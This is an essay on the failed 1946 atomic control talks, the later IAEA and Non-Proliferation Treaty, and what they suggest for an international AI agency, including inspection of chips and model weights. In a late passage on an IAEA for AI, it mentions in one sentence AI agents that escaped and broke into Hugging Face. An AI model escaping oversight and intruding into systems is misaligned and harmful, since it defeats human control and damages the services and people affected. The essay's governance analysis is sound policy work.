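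Baruch left the penalties for governments to negotiate, but wanted them as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested that individuals could face punishment under the principles of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which were then under way.

He then said that "there must be no veto" in the Security Council to protect countries that broke their promise not to use atomic energy for destruction. He argued that there was no time for a long debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

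The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch promised to specify the stages in the Authority's charter, but he gave no dates.

Acheson disliked the emphasis on punishment. He wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet government could only see it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war. Some delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

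### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). Its parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and keeping them, and to destroy all stocks within three months of the convention entering into force. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946), in a secret cable that evening, counted the three months from signature instead. Each party would also have to pass a law within six months to punish violations.

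The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine in mid-1946. Gromyko's draft would have required it to destroy them before any inspectors were in place to check whether other countries were building their own.

Gromyko accepted some form of control and proposed two committees, one to exchange scientific information and another to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy. According to the Australian delegation, the second would study ways to police production, organise control and impose sanctions. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko also warned that no country could keep the secret of atomic energy for ever.

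In late July he rejected the American plan, both as a whole and in its separate parts. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he then told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on a country that broke the ban, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Under this proposal, a permanent member could still veto sanctions against itself.

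By the end of the year the Soviet position on the veto had softened. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov accepted that no country should be able to veto the daily work of inspectors. Gromyko agreed that control bodies could decide by majority "in appropriate cases", as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The remaining dispute about the veto was whether it should apply to punishment.

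### Whether a treaty could get around the veto

The American plan raised the legal question of whether a separate treaty could make a permanent member accept penalties that the UN Charter allowed it to block, but no court ever decided the question.

Gromyko told the commission in December that the proposal contradicted the Charter and undermined the agreement among the five powers on which the Security Council depended. He also objected that the majority placed the new system within the framework of the UN as a whole, rather than specifically within that of the Security Council.

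The majority answered that a state that had voluntarily signed the treaty could not then use its veto to make it useless. Under the majority's draft, once the treaty had defined violations and their punishments, a deliberate violator would have "no legal right, by veto or otherwise", to escape punishment. The commission's working committee approved most of the report but could not agree on this passage, and it specifically recorded the disagreement over the words "by veto or otherwise". Mexico proposed a clause that also ruled out any veto over inspections and the Authority's other work.

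Each side had part of the law right. A separate treaty could not change the Council's voting rules, because that would require an amendment to the Charter. But the veto is a power, and a state can promise not to use one of its powers. The Soviet Union could have agreed never to veto sanctions against a country that broke the atomic treaty. If it had then vetoed them anyway, it would have breached the treaty, but the veto would still have stopped the Council from acting. (The snapback clause of 2015 avoided this problem, but only for Iran.)

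The parties could also have agreed on penalties that did not need the Council, such as having the Authority stop supplying fuel to a violator or having the other parties cut off trade. Military action was harder to arrange without the Council. In July 1946 the American delegation suggested that the treaty define an "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for using an atomic bomb, which would have let other countries act in self-defence without a Council vote. The commission later recommended a weaker version of this idea, under which a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence.

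Several lawyers wanted to bypass the Security Council. *Atomic Bomb*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, reports that a group led by Owen Roberts, who had retired from the US Supreme Court in 1945, considered the UN a mere confederation of states and wanted to replace it. John Foster Dulles, a New York lawyer who later became secretary of state, suggested in November 1945 that the United States let the General Assembly judge what to do. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but its judgment would only have been a recommendation.

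In 1948 Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet lawyer who had been chief prosecutor in Stalin's show trials, attacked international ownership of atomic material as a denial of state sovereignty. This was a weak legal argument because states were free to reject the proposed treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, had held in 1923 that the ability to make binding agreements is itself part of a state's sovereignty.

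Some journalists doubted that the legal question mattered much. In January 1947, Harsch admitted in *Atomic Power* that he had never quite understood how the veto related to controlling atomic energy. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* argued that a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, whatever it had signed.

This argument is persuasive for a country as strong as the Soviet Union, because punishing it would have meant war. A ban on vetoes might still have helped against a smaller country protected by a permanent member. It could also have given other governments a legal reason to join sanctions they would otherwise have avoided.

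### The vote and the end of the talks

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Polish delegate thought it pointless to adopt a report before the five permanent members had agreed on its principles. According to Kihss, the report closely followed the American proposals. Under the proposed treaty, an agency would manage the crucial plants, license and inspect other work, and report serious violations to the treaty's parties, the Assembly and the Council. The treaty would also prevent a violator from using the veto to escape punishment.

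Kihss was too optimistic in calling the result a triumph for the American plan and in describing the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. The commission had only sent a recommendation to the Council, which in March 1947 unanimously told the commission to keep working.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular international inspections of mines and plants, with special investigations if inspectors suspected a violation. Countries would still own the facilities. Most of the commission considered this inadequate, for much the same reasons the American consultants had given the year before. In May 1948 the commission reported a stalemate.

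The United States then asked the Council to approve the majority's plan. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, said that the American proposal to suspend the commission's work would wreck the Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, according to the UN Security Council. The Soviet delegate argued that the commission had already had time to write a convention banning the weapons, according to the United Nations. On 22 June the Soviet Union vetoed the plan. The Council could agree only to pass the reports to the Assembly.

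The Assembly endorsed the majority plan on 4 November 1948, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The vote gave the plan wide political support but created no Authority and bound no state. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the talks stopped in November 1949. The Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

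### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor five days before the commission's 1946 vote. Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents.

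The American plan would also have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors and plant managers. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* argued in 1948 that Soviet leaders considered secrecy one of their best defences, and that the veto protected them from a usually hostile Council majority. An Authority that decided by majority would have given them less protection on a matter they cared about even more.

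Stalin's decision to build a bomb does not prove that he would have refused every agreement. The United States was also making bombs during the talks, and tested two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946. But the Soviet bomb program gives good reason to doubt that a few changes to Baruch's speech would have saved the plan.

Other accounts put more of the blame on American terms. Wu thinks the United States relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Under that plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its uranium and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons and more experience in making them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work by Boudreaux, who argues that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.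 Baruch's refusal to compromise made this worse. *Time* thought his plan sound, but complained that he treated the smallest suggested change as an outrage.

The American government had political and security reasons for these terms. It was offering to give up a monopoly that had cost about $2 billion, and the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that required the country to give up its bombs before inspectors could work in the Soviet Union. Also, if the United States had destroyed its weapons immediately and the Soviet Union had secretly continued its own program, the Soviet Union could have ended up with the only bombs.

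A third explanation is that the two sides disagreed about the order of steps. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the United States wanted international control before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban before it would negotiate seriously about control. Each order required one side to take most of the risk at the beginning. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other required.

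In the autumn of 1948, however, the Soviet Union proposed that a convention on the ban and another on control take effect together. This addressed the dispute over the order of steps, but the majority still rejected the proposal because the two sides disagreed about what control meant. The United States and its allies wanted international ownership and much wider inspection, and the Soviet Union accepted neither.

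The same evidence suggests the veto mattered less than Baruch claimed. Even without his clause on punishment, the United States would have been asking Stalin to hand over his uranium and plants to an organisation he could not control. Distrust between the two governments seems the best explanation for the failure, because it made the protections each wanted unacceptable to the other.

### From Atoms for Peace to the IAEA

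President Dwight Eisenhower tried a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Countries could join without giving up their mines, plants or bombs. The Soviet Union at first asked for a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but later joined the negotiations without one.

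The agency became the IAEA, whose Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. Its Board can make most decisions by majority, and no member has a veto. The agency can send inspectors and check plant designs, as Baruch had wanted, but only with the state's agreement.

The Statute also preserves a small part of the old idea of international custody. It allows the agency to require countries to deposit any plutonium or similar material beyond what they need for activities under agency safeguards. The agency has never put this power into general practice. From 1978 to 1982, governments discussed creating an international plutonium store but could not agree on one. Eisenhower's fuel bank eventually appeared in a limited form. Since 2019, the IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The reserve holds roughly enough to fuel one large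 power reactor.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from doing so. They negotiated the main terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided its parties into two groups, whereas Baruch's plan and Gromyko's draft would have applied the same final rules to everyone. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and to accept IAEA safeguards. The five that had already tested them could keep theirs, and under Article VI every party promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The order of steps, which had divided the governments in 1946, was now much less of a problem for the United States and the Soviet Union, because neither had to give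 up its weapons first.

The table compares the powers in the 1946 plan with the later system.

| Power in the 1946 plan | After 1957 and 1968 |
|---|---|
| Control all uranium and run the dangerous plants | Dropped. Governments and companies own and run them. |
| License other nuclear activities | Dropped. National regulators issue licences, and the IAEA checks designs for safeguards. |
| Inspect for illegal work | Kept in a weaker form, through agreements with individual states. |
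| Develop peaceful uses | Kept, mainly through technical help and standards. |
| Carry out all research on atomic explosives | Dropped. |
| Punish violators without a veto | Dropped. The IAEA has small penalties of its own and refers serious cases to the Security Council. |
| Eliminate national stocks of atomic bombs | Replaced by a duty to negotiate. |

States thus came to rely on the kind of inspection that Barnard and colleagues had called inadequate. Many governments interpret the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy as including uranium enrichment. When inspectors find an enrichment plant, they often have to work out what its owner intends. An international monopoly was meant to avoid this problem.

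Iraq and North Korea partly confirmed the consultants' warning. But the consultants expected rivalry to overwhelm any system that left dangerous plants under national control, and that has not happened. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. Inspections are part of the reason, although many governments were also protected by a nuclear ally or decided that a bomb was not worth building.

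## What the atomic case shows and does not show about AI

Supporters and opponents of an international AI agency both cite the atomic talks of 1946. Some conclude that inspectors cannot control a dangerous technology unless an international body also owns it. Some blame the failure of the talks on the Soviet insistence on the veto, or on the American refusal to give up the bomb before inspections worked. Others conclude from the IAEA that governments should aim for a weaker body from the start. Each argument is based on one part of a complicated history, and some depend much more than others on AI being like atomic energy.

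### How much one case can support

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, made the fullest comparison, covering 1944 to 1951. They chose atomic energy because people recognised its importance at once, the science was moving quickly, and influential Americans seriously considered giving up their monopoly.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between the two cases. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear work, while private companies lead AI development. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres described power as moving from states to a few companies and people, dpa-AFX reported. Atomic energy had little proven economic value by 1951, whereas businesses already use AI widely. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the bomb could do, but the risk of an AI accident was harder to picture when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote. They thought one difference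 would help, because today's great powers know more about each other and have less opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. That has looked less reassuring since 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the talks to fail. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting aims in Europe and Asia, and by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe list more drastic changes that might have, including Stalin's death in 1945 and military parity between the two countries.

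Most arguments from the atomic case are weaker if several obstacles could each have prevented an agreement, because the failure to reach one then does not show which obstacle would prevent an AI treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole episode as a single observation. They advise readers to study how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions, and to rely less on the outcome. Their evidence on those decisions is much better for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because historians have written less about the Soviet side.

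Aviation provides a limited second case. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an essay on AI and international law, discusses Zaidi's history of campaigns to put aircraft and atomic energy under international organisations. Some campaigners wanted an international air force to keep the peace. In 1944 governments instead signed a convention that confirmed each country's sovereignty over its airspace and created an agency to set standards. The path from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA was similar. Many of the same governments made both choices within a few years of each other, so aviation adds only a little evidence.

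### The Charter and the veto

The legal lessons of the atomic case carry over best to AI, because the UN Charter's rules on binding decisions have barely changed since 1946. A 1965 amendment enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, but it kept the veto. A commission created by the General Assembly still cannot bind states. An AI treaty would need American and Chinese consent, just as the atomic treaty needed Soviet consent.

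The General Assembly responded to Soviet vetoes with its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of November 1950, which set up a procedure for recommending collective measures when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The Assembly could use this procedure to recommend a chip embargo against a country that a permanent member was protecting, but no government would have to join the embargo.

Baruch argued that a control system would be worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think he misjudged the issue, because if the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, cooperation would have collapsed anyway and the only serious sanction would have been a threat of war. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, said much the same in 1946, writing that after a violation the other parties would be "free to take what action they feel is necessary", including declaring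 war.

Wallace was mostly right about economic penalties, many of which governments can impose without the Security Council. He was wrong about war, because the UN Charter does not let states use force over a broken treaty. Still, no country is likely to attack the United States or China over a training run, so a veto would make little practical difference if either broke an AI treaty.

The veto matters more when a permanent member of the Security Council protects another country or wants to end monitoring, as Russia did with the North Korea panel in 2024. An AI body with its own founding treaty, budget and inspectors would be safer from such a veto. The IAEA has all three, and no permanent member can close it down with a vote in the Council.

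The American Acheson-Lilienthal report relied more on early warning than on punishment, so its plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Early warning would be less useful for AI, because a forbidden training run might take only a month.

### Uranium, chips and model weights

The same experts thought inspection would fail if countries kept their own mines and plants. This argument depends on the technology being inspected, so applying it to AI requires examining what AI inspectors would have to check.

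Uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can weigh, so an inventory can reveal a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. An inventory will not reveal that a thief has copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that AI researchers tend to compare nuclear material with chips, which are also a scarce physical input that governments can restrict. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid. But training does not use them up, and the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one month and to answer customers' questions the next.

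A chip is like a centrifuge in that it has both peaceful and dangerous uses. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. IAEA inspectors can take a sample at an enrichment plant to see how far the operator has enriched the uranium, but a data centre produces a file, which the operator can encrypt or send elsewhere.

The experts' doubts about inspection are more convincing for AI than they were for atomic energy. Their worry about recruiting good inspectors hardly depends on the technology, and an AI agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay researchers extremely well.

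But their remedy, international ownership, would also be harder to achieve for AI. In 1946 there was almost no civilian atomic industry, and the US government owned the American plants, so it could have handed them over without taking them from a private company. Private companies own most AI data centres, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property.

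Ownership would also give a less clear warning for AI than for atomic energy. An unauthorised uranium mine would have been a violation in itself, but a large data centre outside an AI authority's control might only be serving customers. To get an equally clear warning, the authority would have to own nearly every large data centre, including those that never train a model.

Denatured fuel, the unproven technical fix in the experts' plan, soon drew criticism from other scientists and from General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. Negotiators would take a similar risk by basing an AI treaty on tamper-proof chips that engineers had not yet built and tested.

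Inspection without international ownership has worked better than the experts predicted, but the nuclear system has also had to survive serious failures, including North Korea's bomb. Whether an inspection system for AI could survive similar failures depends on how much harm one model could do. If harm grows gradually with the number of violators, inspectors who catch most of them would be very useful. If a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, as MIRI's researchers believe, an agency with the IAEA's record would not be enough.

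### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

Some researchers have revived the idea of international ownership in the form of a laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop the most advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies, Sophia Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues also return to the 1946 idea of international control. They acknowledge that states would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent.

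Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a joint safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Because nobody else would have to stop work, governments could set up such a project more easily, but it would not replace inspections. CERN's founding convention, in force since 1954, keeps it out of military work and requires it to make its results available. An AI laboratory could hardly publish a dangerous model, so its founders would need a different rule on publication.

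A laboratory with a monopoly would also have to decide where to keep its models. If it kept a model in one place, the host country could seize it and use it the same day. If each partner kept a copy, much as the 1946 plan would have spread atomic plants among countries, every partner could keep using and modifying its copy after the partnership collapsed.

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, shows that governments can share a sensitive technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under a treaty signed in 1970. But A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Pakistan then spent years building a plant from them, whereas someone who left an AI laboratory with a model's weights would already have the finished product.

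### Who gives something up first

Zaidi and Dafoe think disputes over sequence, such as whether controls or disarmament should come first, are hard to avoid in any staged agreement because each stage helps one side more than the other. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States could have learned what it wanted from the survey and then stopped, an option Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a "hidden U.S. veto".

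Wallace criticised the plan for the same reason. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. In his view, the United States was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating.

Inspection created a deeper problem because inspectors who saw enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have seen where to attack. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its nuclear facilities. His proposal was never American policy, but it shows why Soviet leaders might have feared inspections.

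American officials also saw little need to hurry. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a US war plan that assumed the atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet atomic tests. A government that overestimated its lead in AI could also see little need to hurry.

In some ways the order of steps would be easier to settle for AI. A limit on future training runs could bind the United States and China from the same day, without either having to destroy anything. The first declarations would also reveal less, since satellites can already photograph large data centres. The two countries are also closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them.

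But a limit that froze both countries in place would preserve the American lead, and Boudreaux thinks the Baruch Plan looked unfair for that reason. Zaidi and Dafoe point to another obstacle. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. They saw no similar point in AI at which a country would have enough.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI rivals might reach a similar balance if each could sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. This would work only if each side could detect these projects in time, and a mistaken attack could start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

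*Cold War to Code War*, written for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, compares Baruch's failure with the later SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits while remaining rivals. The first SALT agreements, in 1972, limited missile launchers and missile defences. Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, so neither had to admit inspectors. This worked because missile silos, unlike AI training runs, are visible from space.

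### An IAEA for AI

Politicians who compare AI with atomic energy usually have the IAEA in mind. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which cites a Politico interview, Stubb would prefer a similar body within the UN but wants to keep other options open so that governments don't reject it just because of the UN connection. Støre suggested that the G7 and the G20 take up the idea because they are more focused. Neither group has a founding treaty, so neither could give a new body binding powers without negotiating a treaty.

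Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) cautiously concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than targeted enforcement. The history is consistent with this, but it does not prove that the ambitious plan was a mistake, since governments might have needed the failed talks to learn what they could accept.

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, makes a more detailed case for a body like the IAEA. He complains that the UN works on the effects of AI but has no technical staff in the places where companies build it. British and American institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not get the same assurance. He would start with a small UN evaluation unit that companies would invite in on similar terms. In return, the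 companies would get a certificate that countries outside Britain and the United States might trust.

Accascina accepts that the United States and China show little interest in opening their laboratories, but argues that the United States and the Soviet Union looked just as unlikely to cooperate in 1953. He says they created the IAEA within four years because they came to prefer seeing each other's work to secrecy. This misreads the bargain, because the IAEA's Statute did not open either country's weapons plants, and the Soviet Union had no agreement letting inspectors into its civilian plants until 1985. The two governments found it much easier to agree on inspecting other countries.

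For AI, that bargain would leave much of the danger uninspected, because the incidents behind the September appeal involved systems from American companies. An agency that inspected every country except the United States and China could not have examined the agents that later escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

The IAEA could also offer countries that accepted safeguards help with reactors, fuel and training. An AI agency could offer access to models, but the host government might control that access. Accascina reports that the White House used an export-control order to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. A government with that power could probably also stop a company from showing its model to UN evaluators.

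Cooperation without inspection is easier to achieve. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai, has already held its first summit in Beijing. Iranian delegates there asked for an ethics department and fairer access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Such a body may share useful technology, but its existence is little evidence of whether China would admit foreign inspectors.

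Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was technically almost impossible. He pointed out that developers may keep advanced work secret, that AI has a huge number of users, and that it spreads quickly into many other systems. Most of these problems concern the use of finished models. Inspectors could at least count the chips available for training, though he is right that they cannot yet reliably check how a determined government uses them.

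Hatz finds similar objections in the studies she reviewed, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. She replies that a comparison can still be useful despite such differences, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the atomic case, but it gives little support to copying the IAEA.

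Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should spend less time on a worldwide agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that negotiations would take years while companies carried on. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and computer-crime laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The IAEA's history supports his concern about delay, since forty years passed between its Statute and the Additional Protocol that widened inspectors' access. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and those laws also have gaps, since the EU's AI Act mainly covers models on the European market.
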